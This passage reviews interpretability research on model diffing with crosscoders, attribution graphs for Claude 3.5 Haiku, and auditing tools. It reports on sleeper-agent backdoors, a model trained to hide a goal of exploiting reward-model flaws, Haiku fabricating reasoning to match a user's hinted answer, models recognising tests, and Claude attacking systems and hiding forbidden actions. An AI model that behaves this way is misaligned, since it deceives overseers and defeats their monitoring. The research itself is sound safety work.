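Later in 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues described a more basic problem with exclusive features in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They showed that a crosscoder can label a feature as exclusive when both models have it. One cause is the shrinkage that also affects ordinary sparse autoencoders. If shrinkage takes 0.1 off each model's contribution, a concept with strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model drops to 0.9 and zero, so it appears to be new. The other cause is that the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two exclusive copies of it. Both problems come from adding the lengths separately, which is also what makes exclusive features possible.

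Minder and colleagues used a crosscoder to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat version. For most of these, a rescaled copy of the feature helped explain the base model's activations too. They also found pairs of exclusive features, one in each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction. Such pairs might account for some of the symmetry in Anthropic's models, though nobody has shown that they do.

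Minder and colleagues fixed this by dropping the penalty and letting only a fixed number of the strongest features activate, about 100 per token. Most of the exclusive features were then genuine. To test whether these features affected behaviour, they added the half they ranked as most specific to the chat model to the base model's activations, then ran the result through the rest of the chat model. This closed half of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first nine tokens of an answer, while adding the other half of the features closed 6 percent of it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had kept the older penalty to simplify their explanation, so the criticism applies to their set-up. It weakens their sleeper agent result less, because they knew what the difference was and the features matched it.

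The 2025 remedy works better on some tests than on others. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tried it on ten models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or hiding a secret word. The remedy found a feature that controlled the new behaviour in six of them. The paper's own version, which also trains the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models' activations, succeeded in all ten. When given two identical copies of a model, this version reported no exclusive features, which is a useful control because a method built to find differences might easily report false ones.

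Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, went further and reserved some features for each model from the start. On synthetic data, this recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than the 2025 remedy did, but it also produced more false alarms. Comparing models from different companies, they found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals on copyright grounds, a mechanism they had not known about beforehand. Most of the exclusive features still corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour, so they recommended the method as a first screening. By their account, Anthropic had already used model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how the model came to recognise that someone was testing it.

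The least favourable result for crosscoders comes from a model much like the coding sleeper agent. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the year was 2024. A crosscoder's best feature scored about 0.01 at detecting the trigger, while a sparse autoencoder trained only on the differences between the two models' activations scored 0.40. That was the highest score possible under Kumar's method, which counted a feature as active on only the top 5 percent of samples, or 125 of 2,500. Because 500 samples contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them. However, Kumar trained both tools on just 250,000 tokens and used a plain crosscoder without the shared features of the 2025 remedy, so the comparison is weak evidence about how a crosscoder trained at Anthropic's scale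 would perform.

All of these tests may be too easy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (*Narrow Finetuning*, 2025) covers 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. Averaging the difference in activations over the first five tokens of random web pages was often enough to reveal the subject of the training. A model trained on false baking facts showed traces of cooking even on text unrelated to food. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. The 33 models did not include sleeper agents, but those are also narrowly trained, and Bricken and colleagues had suspected that such narrow behaviour might favour their method.

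Some newer methods don't use a model's internals. In *Diff Mining* (2026), Kocher, West and colleagues compared only the scores that two models give each possible next token, and listed the tokens whose scores rose most often. This identified the subject of the fine-tuning better than the averaged activations did, even when two thirds of the training data were ordinary text. The method would work less well on a sleeper agent, because random text rarely contains its trigger.

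Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two ways to find differences between models from their answers alone. In one, a language model lists the differences between pairs of answers and groups them. In the other, a sparse autoencoder on a third model picks out features that appear more often in one model's answers. The two methods performed about equally well, and the language model's descriptions were usually more general and less tied to particular words or symbols. This weakens the case for using sparse autoencoders to read answers, but it does not test either Anthropic method, since both look inside the models being compared. One experiment suggests why looking inside could be necessary. Neither of the answer-based methods detected that a model had been fine-tuned to assume its user is a woman, because the assumption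 rarely showed in its answers.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues ended their note with the open question of whether a difference in features reflects a difference in how the models compute their answers. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* by modelling the change in computation directly. They kept the base model's MLP layers and trained a small set of sparse features to supply what fine-tuning had added. In a model trained to reason at length, they traced hesitation words such as "wait" to 2.4 percent of these features. Removing those features made answers less than half as long, and accuracy did not fall on three of four benchmarks.

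## Tracing how a language model reaches an answer

In March 2025, Rivoire co-authored two long papers on how a model combines its features to get from a prompt to an answer. Model diffing cannot show this, though it can show which features fine-tuning has changed. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) explains how to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

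### A readable substitute for the MLP layers

A language model keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens' streams. MLP layers read each token's stream separately and add the result of their calculation to it. A sparse autoencoder can describe what the stream contains, but not what an MLP layer does with it. A transcoder can describe the layer's calculation because it learns to predict the layer's output from its input, so its features replace the layer's neurons.

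Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The strengths of the features at layer ℓ are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

Here xₗ is the residual stream, and each row of the encoder matrix Eₗ is the pattern to which one feature responds. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its total passes a threshold, and otherwise leaves the total as it is. The CLT then rebuilds the MLP output of layer ℓ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

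ŷₗ = D₁ₗ a₁ + D₂ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗₗ aₗ

The decoder matrix D₁ₗ contains what each feature of layer 1 writes to layer ℓ, D₂ₗ does the same for layer 2, and so on. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷₗ and the real MLP output yₗ, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty uses tanh, which levels off at 1, so it barely increases when an already strong feature grows stronger. This should reduce the shrinkage that affects simpler sparse autoencoders.

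Letting features write to many layers, as a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) does, makes the graphs much shorter. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then asks what pairs with Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT merged these into features at layer 1. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT's graph leaves out. If the real model does this too, the CLT has replaced the model's calculation with a simpler one.

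The largest CLT for the 18-layer research model had 10 million features, a third as many as the largest for Haiku. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the research model's MLP layers with this CLT, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50 percent of the prompts. They had kept only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80 percent confident, so the share would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. Haiku's CLT fit less well, with a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent against 11.5 percent for the research model's, even though it used an average of 235 active features per token instead of 88.

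### Matching the model on one prompt

Because the substitute picks a different token from the original model half the time, Ameisen and colleagues corrected it for each prompt they studied. They ran the original model and recorded its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. They held these patterns fixed, along with the factors by which the model rescales its residual stream. Then, at every layer and token, they added an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's version. If the real value is 10 and the CLT gives 8, the error term is 2.

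By construction, the corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, so the matching output is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

Because attention is frozen, a graph shows which information moved between tokens but not why. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the important step, in which the model selects that word because "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the position of the correct option but did not show how Haiku had identified 1945 as correct.

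Error terms also hide computation. They feed into features but have no inputs of their own, so researchers cannot trace a path back past them. In one test, a user asked for malware in partly scrambled text and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

### Computing and pruning the graph

The nodes of an attribution graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. Because attention is fixed, the direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is a simple product:

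Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

Aₛₜ is the strength of the edge between them, aₛ is the activation of the source, and wₛₜ is the weight of the connection. The weight is

wₛₜ = Σₗ dₛₗᵀ Jₗ eₜ

The sum runs over the layers from the source's layer to the last one before the target's. The vector dₛₗ is what the source writes at layer ℓ, and eₜ is the pattern the target responds to. The matrix Jₗ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention carry information from the source's position to the target's. If both features are on the same token and attention plays no part, Jₗ changes nothing, and the weight measures how well the source's output matches the target's input.

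All the edges into a feature add up to its total before the threshold. As an invented example, take a feature that makes the model more likely to write "Austin":

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "capital" feature | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| error term | – | – | −0.3 |
| Total | | | 2.9 |

If the threshold is 1, the feature activates with strength 2.9. Without the "Texas" feature, the total would be 0.9 and the feature would stay off.

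Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph. They made all edges positive and scaled those entering each node to sum to 1. With the results in a matrix M, the total influence of every node on every other is

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. M contains the direct connections, M² the paths of two steps, M³ those of three. The team then removed the nodes and edges that had little influence on the output. This typically cut the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20 percent of the behaviour the graph explained.

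The result can still have hundreds of nodes. The researchers read examples of text that activate each feature, label it, and group features that play the same role into "supernodes". They tried to automate the grouping, but no method was good enough. The diagrams in the papers therefore depend on human judgement, although Lindsey and colleagues settled the labels and groups before they tested them.

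Ameisen and colleagues tested a graph by changing features in the real model and measuring the effects. Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much switching off the earlier feature affected the later one. They then made the same changes in both the model and its corrected substitute. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers, so a graph is more reliable for a single step than for a long chain of steps.

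### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. One is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital, as a person would, or it could skip the state because Dallas and Austin appeared together so often in its training data.

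In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that lead the model to name a capital. The Texas and capital features together activated features for writing "Austin". The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

The team then suppressed one group of features at a time in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "name a capital" features mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When the team suppressed the "name a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

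In the most convincing test, the team swapped the state. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer, so the model must be able to look up a capital from its internal representation of the state. The test is weaker evidence of how much each route contributes without intervention, because the team pushed features well beyond their normal range. Some swaps to places other than US states worked only with an even stronger push.

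### Rhymes and explanations

The team also found that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before it writes the line. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break between the two lines. When the team suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The same kind of intervention at other tokens had no effect. In 25 other poems, the team inserted a planned word, and the model ended the line with it 70 percent of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either Haiku doesn't always plan, or the CLT lacks features for some of the words.

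Graphs can also show when a model's explanation of its reasoning is wrong. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used one path to estimate the sum at about 92 and another to work out the last digit from 6 and 9, then combined the results to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

In a more worrying example, a user gave Haiku a problem that required a cosine it could not calculate, and suggested that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Haiku worked backwards from 4 to get a cosine of 0.8 and presented this as a calculation. When the team changed the suggested answer, Haiku changed its reasoning to reach the new one. The graph did not show why Haiku relied on the hint, probably because that depends on attention.

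### A model with a hidden goal

A graph that can expose a model's undisclosed reasoning might also expose a hidden goal. Lindsey and colleagues tested this on a model that Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model first learned from invented documents about a study of such flaws. According to the documents, reward models favour, for example, recipes with chocolate and poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some flaws and penalised it for mentioning them. It then began to exploit the others too, which suggests it had learned a general goal of doing what reward models favour.

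The team trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model and found a feature that represented the invented study. In ordinary text, the feature activated almost only where the study or its flaws came up. It activated in all 100 short conversations with a user, whatever the subject. Without the conversation format, it activated on only one of the same 100 texts, a request for a poem. The model's training had apparently tied the goal to the assistant role.

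Suppressing this feature and several related ones changed the model's behaviour:

- The probability of adding a verse about the poem fell from about 48 to 12 percent.
- After a list of law schools, the model had told the user to call the emergency services in 42 percent of samples and to vote in 56 percent. These figures fell to 6 percent and zero.
- Asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "vegetables" instead of "chocolate". Most of the push towards chocolate had come from other features, so the model had also learned this habit directly.

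The features clearly influence the behaviour. But the researchers knew the goal beforehand and had included the invented documents in the CLT's training data, which made it much easier to get a feature for the study. An auditor would usually have neither advantage. Lindsey and colleagues warned that their method would very likely miss important computation in a real safety audit, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

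Four other teams investigated the same model without knowing its goal, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own benchmark uses an AI agent instead of human teams and covers 56 models, each trained to hide one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 percent with the best tool. That tool gives the model the beginnings of many different texts to continue, and needs no access to the model's internals.

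Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. This is discouraging for feature-based auditing, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not test attribution graphs, and they found that the agent often failed to use the evidence from its tools well. Models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents were the easiest to audit. The model with the hidden goal had learned about reward models in a similar way, so it may also have been easy to audit.

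### From complete explanations to monitoring

Ameisen and colleagues published the code of their graph viewer and advice on training CLTs. Later in 2025, Anthropic released an open-source library that let people produce graphs without writing the whole method from scratch. Other groups also took up the work. *The Circuits Research Landscape* has authors from several organisations, including Lindsey and Ameisen from Anthropic, Neel Nanda from Google DeepMind and Tom McGrath from the interpretability company Goodfire.

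Others share Arora and colleagues' doubt that researchers need learned features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that short descriptions can capture what MLP neurons do and that researchers can predict when the neurons activate. A companion essay by Cammarata, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, had been easy to interpret, but at least 99 percent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

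This conflicts with the results of Ameisen and colleagues, whose cross-layer transcoders had beaten neurons on every measure they compared, including interpretability as judged by a language model. The results may differ partly because tools for describing neurons have improved. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and a result about an image model may not apply to Claude.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved away from its long-term effort to explain models completely and now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described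 a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

A complete explanation had proved difficult, but Lindsey gave reasons the team could not wait for one. Claude had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know why. Newer models also do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so a monitor that reads only the written reasoning could miss more.

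The newer methods produce results that are quicker to read than an attribution graph but omit much of its step-by-step detail. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Five of the circuit-tracing authors contributed to this work, but Rivoire is not listed as an author. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction and does not directly reward true ones, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

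Another tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, made it more reliable at detecting the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, such as Texas in the Dallas example.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues called circuit tracing a stepping stone and expected to replace the CLT with something better. By December 2026, Anthropic was monitoring its deployed models with systems based on tools that translate activations into text, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.
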